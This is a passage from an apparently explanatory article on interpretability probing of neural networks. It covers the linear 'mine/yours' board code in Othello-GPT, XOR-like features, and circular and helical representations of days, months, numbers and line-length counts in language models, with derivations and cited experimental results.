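| Linear, mine/yours/empty | not tested | 99.6% | 99.5% |

With the right labels, the linear probe beats the nonlinear one. Lack of data does not explain the linear probe's failure with the old labels, because Nanda and colleagues had 3.5 million games for training and their linear probes converged after around 100,000 samples.

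The directions also work for editing. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction to the residual stream at each layer to turn an opponent's disc into one's own. This left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for edits through the nonlinear probe and 2.72 without an edit. Adding the "empty" direction to remove discs left an average of 0.02 errors, compared with 0.11 for the nonlinear method and 2.73 without an edit. Vector addition is much simpler than gradient descent through a nonlinear probe, and it works at least as well. The edits have to cover enough layers, perhaps because later layers still use information that earlier ones wrote to the stream.

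Some attention heads also fit this description. One type attends only to the current player's moves, and another attends only to the opponent's. Each head switches between the odd and even moves as the turn changes. Hazineh and colleagues found that nearly all the heads in the third and fourth layers of their network were of these two types.

Nanda and colleagues also trained a linear probe for whether the latest move had flipped a disc, a variable defined without reference to color. The probe reached an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 97%. When they subtracted the probe's direction for a flipped disc, the network's predictions largely matched the board without that flip, with 0.486 errors instead of 1.686.

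### Why the two linear error rates differ

The linear probe's error rate was 20.4% in the original paper and 25% (reported as 75.0% accuracy) in the later one, although both papers used the same trained network and the same kind of probe. Nanda and colleagues do not explain the difference.

The choice of moves could explain only part of the gap between the later paper's 75.0% and the original 79.6%. In his first experiments, Nanda left out the first five and last five positions of each game, and he believed that Li and colleagues had used whole games. The opening is easier for a probe because nearly every square is still empty. If the later paper left out the same positions, its 75.0% covers 49 of the 59 positions in a game. Even a perfect score on the other ten would raise the total only to (49 × 0.75 + 10)/59, or 79.2%, still below the original figure.

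The two papers' baselines suggest another difference in training or scoring. For a linear probe on a random network, Li and colleagues report an error rate of 26.7% (73.3% accuracy), while Nanda and colleagues report 37% accuracy, well below the 62% for guessing. The papers also divided their data differently. Li and colleagues split individual pairs of activations and square states at random, so positions from one game could appear in both training and test data, while Nanda and colleagues tested on separate games. The cause of the gap of about 5 points remains unclear, but it is small next to the roughly 20 points between the linear and nonlinear probes.

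### Why a linear probe cannot find the color

Let s be the side to move and c the color of the disc on a particular square, each 1 for black and −1 for white. Let p be 1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Then c = s·p.

| Side to move | Owner of the disc | s | p | c = s·p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Player to move | 1 | 1 | 1 (black) |
| Black | Opponent | 1 | −1 | −1 (white) |
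| White | Player to move | −1 | 1 | −1 (white) |
| White | Opponent | −1 | −1 | 1 (black) |

A disc is black when s and p are equal and white when they differ. This is the equality problem from the example with a and b, where no linear score gets all four cases right. Researchers often call it an XOR problem, after "exclusive or", the function that is true when exactly one of two conditions holds.

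Suppose that the four cases are equally likely, so that s and p are independent and each averages zero. The covariance of c with s is then the average of s·p·s. Since s² = 1, this is the average of p, which is zero. In the same way, the covariance of c with p is the average of s, which is also zero. Neither variable alone carries any linear information about the color. If a probe predicts c with the score αs + βp + γ, its mean squared error is

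E[(c − αs − βp − γ)²] = 1 + α² + β² + γ².

This is smallest when α, β and γ are all zero, so the best linear prediction is a constant. Logistic regression, the usual method for training probes, gives the same result. Its loss is convex, and its gradient is zero at zero weights because the same two covariances are zero, so zero weights minimize the loss.

A linear rule can be more accurate than guessing. For instance, "black if s + p is greater than 1, otherwise white" is right in three of the four cases. But training minimizes the loss instead of the number of mistakes, so a probe trained in the usual way should end up guessing.

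If we keep only the positions with black to move, s = 1 and c = p, so the direction for p predicts the color perfectly. With white to move, c = −p, and the same direction works with its sign reversed. This explains why Nanda's two probes were nearly negatives of each other. When the training data contain equal numbers of both kinds of position, the two directions cancel.

A nonlinear probe can read s and p and multiply them, and Nanda suspected that the original probe did so. This would also explain why edits made with that probe worked. To change the probe's output for one square, gradient descent can reverse p while leaving s alone. That moves the activation vector along the direction that the network uses, even though the method does not assume a linear code.

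### Why the accuracy stops at 75%

A linear probe that can only guess a square's color should still be able to tell whether the square is empty. A square becomes occupied once a player moves there and never becomes empty again, so the list of moves is enough to determine which squares are empty, without tracking flips. Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe could tell empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy after the first layer's attention heads.

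Let e be the average share of empty squares. A probe that recognizes all of them and guesses the colors of the rest scores

e + (1 − e)/2.

The board starts with four discs and gains one per move. Over the 59 positions of a full game, an average of 30 of the 64 squares are empty, so e is about 47%. The estimate is then 73%, close to the observed 75%. (Li and colleagues give 52.95% for always answering "empty", which agrees with this count if it is an error rate. A footnote in their paper puts that error rate at 47%, which does not.)

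The remaining two points require the probe to get about 53% of the colors right. A likely reason is that p does not quite average zero. The player who has just moved has added one disc and flipped at least one more, and so tends to own slightly more than half of the discs. If a typical move flips one or two discs, the average lead is 1.5 to 2.5 discs out of about 34, and the player who has just moved owns 52 to 54% of them. A linear probe can use the side to move to favor that player's color. This rough estimate puts the expected accuracy at about 75%.

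*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing probes on the network's activations with linear probes given only where the players placed their discs, without the flips. The probes given only the placements classify squares as black, white or empty with about 76% accuracy. The paper concludes that disc placement explains everything a linear probe reads about the absolute colors.

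When each square is labelled mine, theirs or empty, the list of moves alone gives 80% accuracy, and adding the network's activations raises this by 18 points. A linear probe with these labels therefore recovers information about flips, which the network could not have copied from the list of moves.

### Olah's prediction

After finishing his experiments, Nanda learned that Olah and Martin Wattenberg, a co-author of the original Othello paper, had discussed the same question. According to Nanda, Olah had predicted that the nonlinear probe was doing a computation on top of a linear representation. Wattenberg thought that the code was nonlinear, though he later co-wrote the paper that reported a linear code.

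This is some evidence for the linear representation hypothesis, because Olah made the prediction when the published results suggested otherwise, and about a network he had not chosen to suit the hypothesis. But Nanda's account is second-hand, and the prediction he reports did not name the variables. A prediction that some linear description exists is hard to refute, because researchers can try another description after each failed probe.

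The Othello result is convincing because the new description has so little freedom. It changes the labels by a single rule for all 64 squares, and Nanda found that rule by examining a neuron instead of searching through possible labels for a good fit. The edits then confirmed it on a different measure, the network's choice of moves. This is good evidence about one feature of one small network. It fits the weak version of the hypothesis but does little to establish the strong one.

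### Later work on Othello and chess

The linear code also appears in smaller networks, where it may have no effect on the moves. Hazineh and colleagues trained Othello networks with one to eight layers. A linear probe for "mine" and "yours" reached 90.8% accuracy at the first layer of the eight-layer network, and it was about as accurate in the one-layer network. But editing the code in the one-layer network did not change its moves as it should have. In a network with four layers and one attention head per layer, the edits worked much as they did in the largest network.

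Edits in the largest network worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits in the last two layers had no visible effect, although the probe was near its peak accuracy there. By those layers, the network has probably already used the board to choose its moves.

The network's moves also depend on more than its representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of the game, the network often computed the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than the board. It may use shortcuts when few squares remain empty and most of them are legal. Even so, editing the board representation in this half of the game reduced the average number of errors from 1.988 to 0.112, so the network still relied on it.

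*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) checked whether the network stores the board in more than one place. A linear probe for each square reached 99.4% accuracy. The researchers then removed the two directions each square's probe used and trained a new probe on what was left. It scored 33%, which the paper describes as chance. Always answering "empty" would be right about 47% of the time, so this score presumably weights the three classes equally. The result suggests that the network has no second linear copy of the board.

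Each square has its own linear probe, even though the distinction between "mine" and "yours" is the same on every square. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) treats squares and colors as distinct concepts and looks for the structure the separate probes share.

Language models trained on chess games show the same pattern. According to *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024), earlier studies found that linear probes for chess pieces worked with the labels "mine" and "yours" but not with "white" and "black". Nanda mentions that Haoxing Du observed something similar in networks that play Go. In all three games, the two sides take turns and follow nearly the same rules, so the mine/yours code is useful for the same reason.

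However, the 2024 paper's chess measurements can't distinguish between the two descriptions. The paper probes the board state only at the periods in the written record of a game, where it is always white's turn. At those points "mine" always means white, so a linear probe should do equally well with either set of labels. Probing only there would not have revealed the problem that Li and colleagues ran into.

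### When a network stores the product as well

The derivation assumes that the network stores s and p but not their product. If the network also computed s·p and represented it along its own direction, a linear probe for color would succeed. Large language models sometimes represent a combination of features this way even when the combination seems useless.

In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, Sam Marks (2024) gave the language model LLaMA-2-13B statements about the locations of cities. Each began with "Alice:" or "Bob:", and half contained the word "not". He then trained linear probes to detect whether a statement began with "Alice:" or contained "not", but not both. There is no obvious reason for a language model to compute this, yet the probes were almost perfectly accurate on new statements. The same was true of every other pair of features he tried.

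Marks repeated the test after shuffling the model's weights. Linear probes could still detect "Alice:" and "not" separately, but the probe for the combination did no better than 75%, the best score a linear rule can get from s and p alone. The high dimension of the activation vector therefore can't explain the earlier result on its own, and the combination must depend on something the model learned in training.

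Marks was not satisfied with any explanation, including his own. The model may compute other useful features that correlate with the combination, and a probe can add up many such weak signals. One reply to his post, *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, suggests interference. If the same neurons help compute two features, the output for one depends partly on whether the other is present, and products of features arise as a side effect. Another reply sorts the mechanisms into two classes. The main question is whether the model computes such combinations because they are useful or produces them by accident.

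The side-effect explanations fit one of Marks's observations. The word "not" and the name "Alice" showed up among the three directions in which the activations varied most, but their combination appeared only from about the sixth direction onwards. A linear probe can read a signal this weak if it has enough data.

Othello-GPT seems to store almost nothing of this kind for color, and the relation between Nanda's two probes is further evidence of this. Suppose a disc adds p·u + c·v to the activation vector, where u is the direction for mine and yours, and v is a direction for black and white at right angles to u. With black to move, p = c, so the disc adds c(v + u). With white to move, p = −c, so it adds c(v − u). In the simplest case, the two probes learn the directions v + u and v − u. These are at right angles if u and v are equally long, and are exact negatives only if v is zero. Nanda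 found that the two probes were nearly exact negatives of each other.

The network doesn't need v to determine which moves are legal, because legality doesn't depend on the absolute colors once the owner of each disc is known. Limited space may be another reason to omit v. By Nanda's estimate, the existing code already takes up to 128 of the 512 dimensions, two for each square, and absolute colors would need up to 64 more.

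The same algebra predicts what happens when a researcher trains a probe under one condition and applies it under another. A probe trained with black to move has weights v + u. With white to move, its score is

c(v + u)ᵀ(v − u) = c(|v|² − |u|²).

If v is longer than u, the probe still gives the right color. If the two are equally long, the score is zero and the probe does no better than chance. In Othello-GPT, v is close to zero, so the probe gives the wrong color for almost every disc. Marks found a less extreme case in LLaMA-2-13B. A probe for whether a statement was true, trained only on statements that began with "Alice:", worked about as well on statements that began with "Bob:". But a probe trained on statements without "not" was much less reliable on statements that contained it.

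## Features that need more than one dimension

The linear probes for disc color in Othello-GPT failed because the network encodes a different variable. A probe for the day of the week can target the right variable and still do poorly if it predicts only one number, because language models arrange the seven days in a circle, which takes two dimensions to represent.

### How linear probes read a plane

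Suppose a feature has two coordinates, z₁ and z₂, and the network adds z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ to the activation vector, where v₁ and v₂ are orthogonal unit vectors. If nothing else in the activation vector varies within the plane they span, a linear probe with weights v₁ recovers z₁ and one with weights v₂ recovers z₂, each up to a constant. The encoding is therefore linear in Olah's sense, although no single direction encodes the whole feature.

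A linear probe can also read any weighted sum of z₁ and z₂. It can fail when the target is some other function of the two, such as the angle of a point on a circle.

### The days of the week on a heptagon

Number the days d = 0 to 6, starting with Monday, and place them at the corners of a regular heptagon with radius 1. Day d then has the angle θ = 2πd/7 and the coordinates cos θ and sin θ. A linear regression that predicts the day number from these coordinates has the form

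d̂ = 3 + A cos θ + B sin θ,

where 3 is the average day number. Over the seven days, the cosine and the sine each average zero, their squares each average 1/2, and their product averages zero. The best A is therefore twice the average of d cos θ, and the best B is twice the average of d sin θ. These averages are −1/2 and −½ cot(π/7), or about −1.04, which gives

d̂ = 3 − cos θ − 2.08 sin θ.

| Day | Number | cos θ | sin θ | Prediction | Error |
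|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Tuesday | 1 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Wednesday | 2 | −0.22 | 0.97 | 1.20 | −0.80 |
| Thursday | 3 | −0.90 | 0.43 | 3.00 | 0.00 |
| Friday | 4 | −0.90 | −0.43 | 4.80 | 0.80 |
| Saturday | 5 | −0.22 | −0.97 | 5.25 | 0.25 |
| Sunday | 6 | 0.62 | −0.78 | 4.00 | −2.00 |

The variance of the predictions is (A² + B²)/2, or about 2.66, and the variance of the day numbers is 4. R², the share of the variance that the regression explains, is therefore 0.66. For n equally spaced points, the same calculation gives

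R² = 6 / [(n² − 1) sin²(π/n)].

This is 0.63 for the twelve months, and it approaches 6/π², or about 0.61, as the points fill the circle.

Sunday and Monday, where the numbering restarts, have the largest errors and account for 85% of the squared error. They are neighbors on the circle, but their numbers are six apart, and a linear function of the coordinates can't jump like that. If we start the numbering on Thursday instead, the large errors move to Wednesday and Thursday and R² stays the same, so these errors come from how we numbered the days.

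If we instead train one linear regression to predict cos θ and another to predict sin θ, both fit perfectly, because these are the coordinates. We can then compute the angle and the day number from the two outputs. This computation is nonlinear, but we do it outside the network, so it isn't part of how the network encodes the day.

### When a linear probe succeeds anyway

A yes-or-no probe for a single day works too. For Monday, the probe can use the score cos θ − 0.8, which is 0.2 for Monday, −0.18 for Tuesday and Sunday, and lower for the rest. This corresponds to a straight line that cuts Monday's corner off the heptagon, and similar lines cut off the other corners. A line can also cut off several neighboring days, such as the weekend. A researcher who trains only probes like these will get perfect results and may conclude that each day has its own direction, even though all seven share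 a plane.

Whether the probe identifies Monday here depends on the training method. Logistic regression will find a line that separates Monday from the other days, but a least-squares regression with labels of 1 for Monday and 0 for other days gives Monday a score of only 3/7. With the usual cut-off of 1/2, it would classify every day as not Monday.

No line in the plane can separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other four days, because the segment from Monday to Wednesday crosses the segment from Tuesday to Thursday. The crossing point lies between two "yes" days and also between two "no" days, so a linear score would have to be both positive and negative there. The probe therefore fails even though linear probes can recover each day's position in the plane.

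The limit of 0.66 also applies only to the plane. Activation vectors have many other dimensions, and the seven days may differ in those too. If the network also places the days on a second circle, in another plane, at twice the angle, a regression that uses both planes reaches an R² of 0.87. A third circle at three times the angle raises it to 1. Without noise, even tiny extra circles would be enough, because the probe can give them large weights. So a good linear fit to the day number doesn't rule out a circle.

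### Changing the day inside a language model

Engels and colleagues tested whether language models use such circles. They asked models to complete prompts like "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". There were 49 weekday prompts (seven starting days times seven durations) and 144 month prompts.

| Model | Weekdays correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
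| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Guessing would give about 7 and 12 correct answers, so GPT-2 can't do either task. But it also has circles for days and months, so finding a circle doesn't show that a model can calculate with it.

For the two larger models, Engels and colleagues edited the activation vector at the token for the starting day or month. They first reduced the vector to its five principal components, the directions in which it varied most across the prompts. They did this to avoid overfitting, since 49 prompts are few compared with the number of dimensions in the vector. They then trained a "circular probe", a linear map P from the five components to cos θ and sin θ.

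To change the day, they replaced the activation vector with

h\* = h̄ + WᵀP⁺(c − PWh̄).

Here h̄ is the average activation vector over all prompts, W extracts the five components, P⁺ (the pseudoinverse of P) converts a position in the plane back into five components, and c is the new day's point on the circle. Applying the circular probe to h\* gives exactly c. Everything else in the vector takes its average value. The edit uses only the new day's ideal position, without any activations from a prompt that mentions that day.

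They made 294 such changes for weekdays and 1,584 for months. They measured the model's score (logit) for the original answer minus that for the answer the edit should produce, so a negative difference means success. In the early layers, setting the point on the circle worked almost as well as copying the whole activation vector from a prompt with the new day, and usually better than copying only the five components. The effect dropped around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last token.

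They also moved the point off the circle in layer 5 of Mistral 7B, trying 100 angles and distances from 0 to twice the radius, and recorded which day the model then favored. The results suggested that the angle encodes the day, but seven separate directions in the plane would give much the same results, because the test records only the top answer. Researchers disagree about what the positions between the days mean. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) found that distances along such curves match differences in the model's output, while *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found that the weekdays act more like seven discrete states.

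The researchers also tested a plane that they had not fitted to these prompts. They had found it in layer 8 of Mistral 7B by grouping the directions of a sparse autoencoder. Fitting a circle in this plane and editing it gave an average logit difference of −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the circular probe. These differences correspond to the new answer being about 7 times as likely as the old one with this plane, and 13 times as likely with the circular probe.

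The autoencoder's plane transferred to other layers much better than the circular probe did. When Engels and colleagues applied both layer-8 probes to layer 6, the autoencoder's plane still gave −2.32, while the circular probe gave 0.029, which is no effect. A circular probe trained on layer 6 did work, so the circle was present in that layer. Ordinary linear probes can fail similarly when researchers apply them to another layer. The contrast between the two probes suggests that the five components from 49 prompts included details specific to layer 8, and that the autoencoder came closer to a plane that the layers share.

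### What averaging out the rest assumes

Engels and colleagues averaged out the rest of the activation vector because the model might store the day there as well. If they had changed only the circle, a second copy of the old day could have interfered with the edit.

Because the experiment averages out everything else at that token, it can't show that the circle is the only code for the day. Suppose the model also had seven separate directions, one per day, and normally relied on both codes equally. Averaging would make the seven directions uninformative, so the circle would determine the answer. The result shows that the circle is sufficient when nothing else at that token varies. To show that the model depends on the circle in a normal run, one would have to remove it and leave the rest unchanged.

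Averaging also assumes that the model doesn't need anything else that varies at that token. In these prompts the duration comes before the day, so the day's activation vector may contain information about the duration, which averaging would erase. The results closely match those from copying the whole vector, which suggests that losing this information does little harm. Averaging also assumes that the model handles an average vector normally, even though no real prompt may produce one.

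The circle may have scored better than the five components partly because of the averaging. The five-component baseline left the rest of the vector unchanged, including any trace of the old day.

### The model may not calculate on the circle

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B adds to a day or month by converting it to a number, doing ordinary addition, and converting the sum back. It does not rotate the circle, for example by two steps to add two days to Monday. For six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then maps 14 to February.

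They searched the last token's activation vector for small subspaces that hold the starting month, the duration and the answer. To test a subspace, they copied its contents from one prompt to another and checked whether the answer changed as predicted. Just before the feed-forward part of layer 18, they could swap the starting month or the duration with over 95% success. Just after that part, success for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and the answer became available instead. The same happened with weekdays, hours and plain sums. But probes could not reliably find a circle for the answer at that token until layers 22 to 25, well after the model had combined the inputs.

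The most convincing test copies the answer from a month question into a plain addition problem. The model then outputs the sum as a number in over 60% of cases, counting cases where the number is exactly 100 too large. Sums of 9 and 21 both correspond to September and would be the same point on a circle of twelve months. The model outputs different numbers for them, so it can't have been using only that circle at layer 18. In the other direction, copying the result of 6 + 8 into a month question makes the model answer "February". Copying in this direction worked at least 40% of the time on all three calendar and clock tasks, and for months it was about as accurate as the model's normal answers.

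This limits what the earlier interventions show. Engels and colleagues called the circles the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks. Their experiments show that the circle can set the starting day, but a model that reads the day from the circle and then adds ordinary numbers would give the same results. Feucht and colleagues tested only Llama-3.1-8B, so Mistral 7B may work differently.

If the model doesn't add on the circle, why does it have one? Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace it to the training text. How often two months appear together depends only on the number of months between them. Let c(i − j) be this frequency for months i and j, and let ω = 2π/12. If we multiply the table of frequencies by the wave e^{iωj} (i in the exponent is the imaginary unit, and the wave combines a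 cosine and a sine), each row m gives

Σⱼ c(m − j) e^{iωj} = ĉ(ω) e^{iωm},

where ĉ(ω) is a constant. The table only rescales the wave, so the cosine and the sine are natural axes for summarizing it. If nearby months appear together most often, the slowest wave is the strongest one that varies, and a compressed summary will place the months on a circle. Karkada and colleagues prove that this kind of symmetry determines the geometry of word embeddings, and find that the predictions match large language models. The circle persisted even when they removed every sentence that mentions two months. This also makes sense of GPT-2, which has the circles without being able to do the arithmetic.

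### Numbers as a helix

Numbers combine a line with several circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three language models represent the numbers from 0 to 99 when they add them. They approximated the activation vector for a number a as a matrix times the list

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The first entry increases steadily with the number, and each value of T adds a circle that the numbers go around once every T steps. With one circle, the shape is a helix, like a coiled spring. A number's position on the circle with period 10 gives its last digit, and its position on the circle with period 2 shows whether it is odd or even. The full list has nine entries, though the sine for T = 2 is zero for every whole number.

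To test whether the models use this code, the researchers ran a model on one sum, replaced the activation vector of its first number with the helix's approximation for a different number, and measured how much the score for the new sum increased. In GPT-J, copying the real activation vector for the new number raised the score by 8.34 at the best layer. The helix raised it by 7.21, nine principal components by 6.13, and a polynomial with nine terms by 3.09. The helix also has nine terms, so its larger effect than the polynomial's shows that the waves matter. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect.

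Removing the helix from the activation vector damaged addition about as much as removing the whole vector. The weekday experiments lack this kind of evidence that the model depends on the feature. But the helix does not fully describe how the model represents numbers. It did worse than the principal components on integer division, on solving a simple equation and on multiplying by 1.5, where it scored 5.16 and they scored 6.65.

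### Probes built from waves

A linear probe for a number's value can use the linear component of the helix, and its predictions will correlate with the true value but may rarely match it exactly. For numbers from 0 to 999, a typical error of 0.5 requires an R² of 0.999997. Researchers who round the output of a linear regression to the nearest whole number may therefore report low accuracy even when the fit looks excellent.

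Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, argue that earlier probes underestimated language models for this kind of reason. They probed input embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. Each number has only one such vector, so a probe has to identify numbers that were not in its training data. An ordinary classifier with a separate set of weights for each number can't do this, because it never learns the weights for the missing numbers.

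Their solution was to build the weights from waves. The probe's score for the number n is

sₙᵀW_outᵀW_in x,

where x is the embedding and sₙ is a fixed list of sines and cosines evaluated at n. Training finds the matrices W_in and W_out, and the waves then supply the weights for numbers that the probe has never seen. This probe identified numbers with near-perfect accuracy in most of the models, and beat linear regression, a version that predicts the logarithm, and a version based on binary digits. It scored zero on random vectors and on embeddings that the researchers had shuffled among the numbers.

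The new probe is a linear classifier whose weights follow a pattern, since for any given n the score is a weighted sum of the entries of x. Its success is evidence for a linear code in several dimensions, and the old probes failed because of the way they represented the target variable. Kadlčík and colleagues write that this result contradicts an earlier finding that models encode numbers linearly, but it contradicts only the idea of a simple number line.

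A follow-up, *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025), extended the result to the activation vectors inside six models and to numbers in ordinary text. Accuracy exceeded 80% in all but two cases and 90% in most. Most of the weaker results were in the first and last layers, where the information is spread over more components. Probes trained only on mathematical expressions did not transfer well to ordinary text, while those trained on ordinary text worked on both.

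Unlike the other models' embeddings, those of OLMo 2 32B show little sign of waves, and the wave-based probe did badly on them. Yet the model made errors on only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions, so it must represent numbers in some other way, perhaps after the first layer. The wave-based probe can therefore fail for the same reason as the older probes.

### Circles that a linear probe cannot use

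Researchers often find circles by averaging the activation vectors for each value and plotting the averages. The averages can form a clear pattern even when the individual vectors overlap too much for a probe to tell the values apart.

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show this for numbers. They looked for periodic patterns in number embeddings with a Fourier transform, which measures the strength of each wave. Strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 appeared in every system they examined, and even in how often each number occurs in text. They then trained linear probes to predict a number's remainder after division by T, and scored the probes with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for guessing and 100% for perfect predictions.

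With T = 10, the probe reached 85% on a transformer, while on an LSTM (an older type of recurrent network) trained on the same text it did no better than guessing. The LSTM had the stronger wave with period 10, but numbers with the same last digit were spread so widely, and in such unfavorable directions, that the ten groups overlapped. Fu and colleagues prove that linear probes can't beat guessing without a wave of the right period, and that even an arbitrarily strong wave doesn't guarantee success. The theorem covers only linear probes, so the information may still be available in another form.

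The weekday circle has a similar but less severe problem in ordinary text. Gupta and colleagues took web page excerpts that ended in the name of a day and projected the last activation vector of each onto the circle's plane. The vectors for one day typically lay 0.65 radii from their average, while neighboring days were only 0.90 radii apart (the distance in a regular heptagon is 0.87). When the researchers replaced the final day in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average over the seven versions, the scatter fell to 0.23 radii.

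The text before the day mostly shifts the whole circle without changing its shape or orientation. A probe restricted to the plane would confuse neighboring days because it can't separate the shift from the day. A linear probe on the whole activation vector might do better if other directions indicate how far the text has shifted the circle, because it could then subtract the shift.

### Counting characters along a curve

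*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example of a linear probe succeeding on a multidimensional feature. The paper studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model has to track how many characters the current line contains, although its input consists of tokens of different lengths.

A linear regression on the activation vector after the first layer predicts the character count with an R² of 0.985, but the model doesn't store the count along a line. The average activation vectors for counts from 1 to 150 follow a twisting curve, and it takes six dimensions to capture 95% of their variance. The regression works because a curve with enough twists can have a direction along which it advances fairly steadily, much as extra circles improve the fit to the day number.

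Gurnee and colleagues also trained a classifier with 150 outputs, one for each character count, and its typical error was 5 characters. If the counts were spread evenly over the range, the regression's R² of 0.985 would correspond to a similar error. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would have no reason to suspect that the representation is curved.

The model uses these six dimensions. Removing them from an early layer substantially affected its predictions only where the next token was a line break. Setting them to their average values for another count at the last two tokens in three neighboring layers changed whether the model started a new line.

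The extra dimensions make it possible to represent counts precisely without very long vectors. If the counts from 1 to 150 lay along a single direction with enough space between neighbors, the vector for 150 would have to be far longer than the vector for 1, which causes problems in a transformer. On a curve, the vectors can have similar lengths and still be far enough apart.

The other is comparison. The model needs to detect when the count i is slightly below the line width k, and attention heads compare two vectors by multiplying them. If each quantity were a single number, the product would be proportional to ik, which keeps growing with i and has no peak near the end of the line. Now suppose instead that both quantities lie on circles, at angles φi and φk, and that a head rotates one circle by φr. The product of the two vectors is then

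cos(φ(k − i − r)),

which is largest when exactly r characters remain. The real curves are more complicated than circles, but Gurnee and colleagues found heads that line them up with an offset in this way. Several heads with different offsets work together, because a single one gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters.

Before they found this mechanism, the researchers tried probing without examining the model's features and made little progress. In hindsight, they had trained probes for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly, such as a mixture of the current position and the line width. A change of variable and a multidimensional feature can therefore occur in the same problem. Others have since tested models with public weights on the task, and *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports that size alone does not determine how well these models predict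 line breaks.

A regression on cos θ and sin θ works only if the researcher already expects a circle, and few would guess the right targets for a curve in six dimensions. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) avoids this guess by learning the shape from examples. It fits a linear map from the activation vector to a small subspace, and a second map from each value of the variable to a position in that subspace. The researcher still has to specify the variable, and the method assumes that this variable is independent of everything else the activation vector encodes.

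## Testing whether a multidimensional feature splits into simpler ones

Two dimensions of an activation vector can hold one two-dimensional feature, such as the day of the week, or two unrelated one-dimensional features. If any two directions counted as a two-dimensional feature, the claim that language models have such features would be trivial. Engels and colleagues therefore defined what it means for a feature not to split into simpler ones, and proposed two scores that measure how close a feature comes to splitting. They then searched language models for features whose scores showed they were far from splitting.

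### Independent parts and parts that never occur together

Let f be the vector of a feature's components, and consider only the inputs on which the feature is active. The feature is reducible if some rotation R and shift c turn f into two shorter vectors a and b,

Rf + c = (a, b),

whose joint distribution meets at least one of two conditions:

1. The feature is separable: p(a, b) = p(a) p(b). Knowing a then gives no information about b.
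2. The feature is a mixture: p(a, b) = w p(a) δ(b) + (1 − w) p′(a, b). On a share w of the inputs, b is exactly zero (this is what δ expresses) and only a varies. The other inputs follow a distribution p′ that never overlaps with the first part.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift achieves either.

Latitude and longitude illustrate the first condition. Every place has both, but they are two features if knowing a place's latitude doesn't help predict its longitude. Real places don't quite meet this condition, because longitude can narrow down latitude. For example, a place near 150 degrees west is probably in Alaska, Hawaii or French Polynesia. Whether a feature is reducible therefore depends on the inputs as well as on the network.

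A one-hot code for dog breeds illustrates the second condition. The code has one component per breed, equal to 1 for that breed and 0 for all others. With three breeds, the vectors are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Let a be the first component and b the other two. Then b is zero for the first breed and a is zero for the others, so a and b are never both nonzero. Splitting b the same way leaves three one-dimensional features.

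The definition allows rotations because independent features can look dependent in the wrong axes. In the earlier example with two neurons, the neurons' outputs depend on each other, but a 45-degree rotation separates the encoded variable from the quantity t, which are independent.

However, a rotation cannot separate features whose directions are not at right angles. In the earlier example, a network adds (1, 0) for "cat" and (1, 1) for "happy". Suppose each is present half the time, independently of the other. The four possible sums are (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 1). No rotation makes the two coordinates of these points independent, although a matrix that also changes the angle between the axes would. The definition therefore suits features whose directions are at right angles, or close enough that noise hides the difference.

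### Two scores for degrees of reducibility

Real data almost never satisfy either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no definition with two scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between a and b that any rotation can achieve:

S(f) = min I(a; b), where I(a; b) = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))].

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other, and it is zero if they are independent. Despite the index's name, a low value means the feature is close to separable.

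The ε-mixture index is the largest share of points that fit into a thin band:

M_ε(f) = max P(|v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²]).

The maximum is over all directions v and shifts c. The band runs at right angles to v, and its width is proportional to the typical size of v·f + c. Suppose a plane holds two features that never occur together, and the first is active on 60% of inputs. A band along the first feature's axis contains those 60%, so the index is about 0.6, as *Notes on Geometry Papers* points out. A high value means the feature is close to a mixture.

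A rotation in two dimensions is described by a single angle, so Engels and colleagues try 1,000 angles. They center the points and rescale them so that their average squared length is 2. For each angle, they sort the points into a 40 × 40 grid over a 6 × 6 square and compute the mutual information from the share of points in each cell. For the mixture index, they set ε to 0.1 and replace the sharp edge of the band with a gradual one so that gradient descent can adjust v and c. The edge becomes sharp again over 10,000 steps.

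### Squares, heptagons and circles

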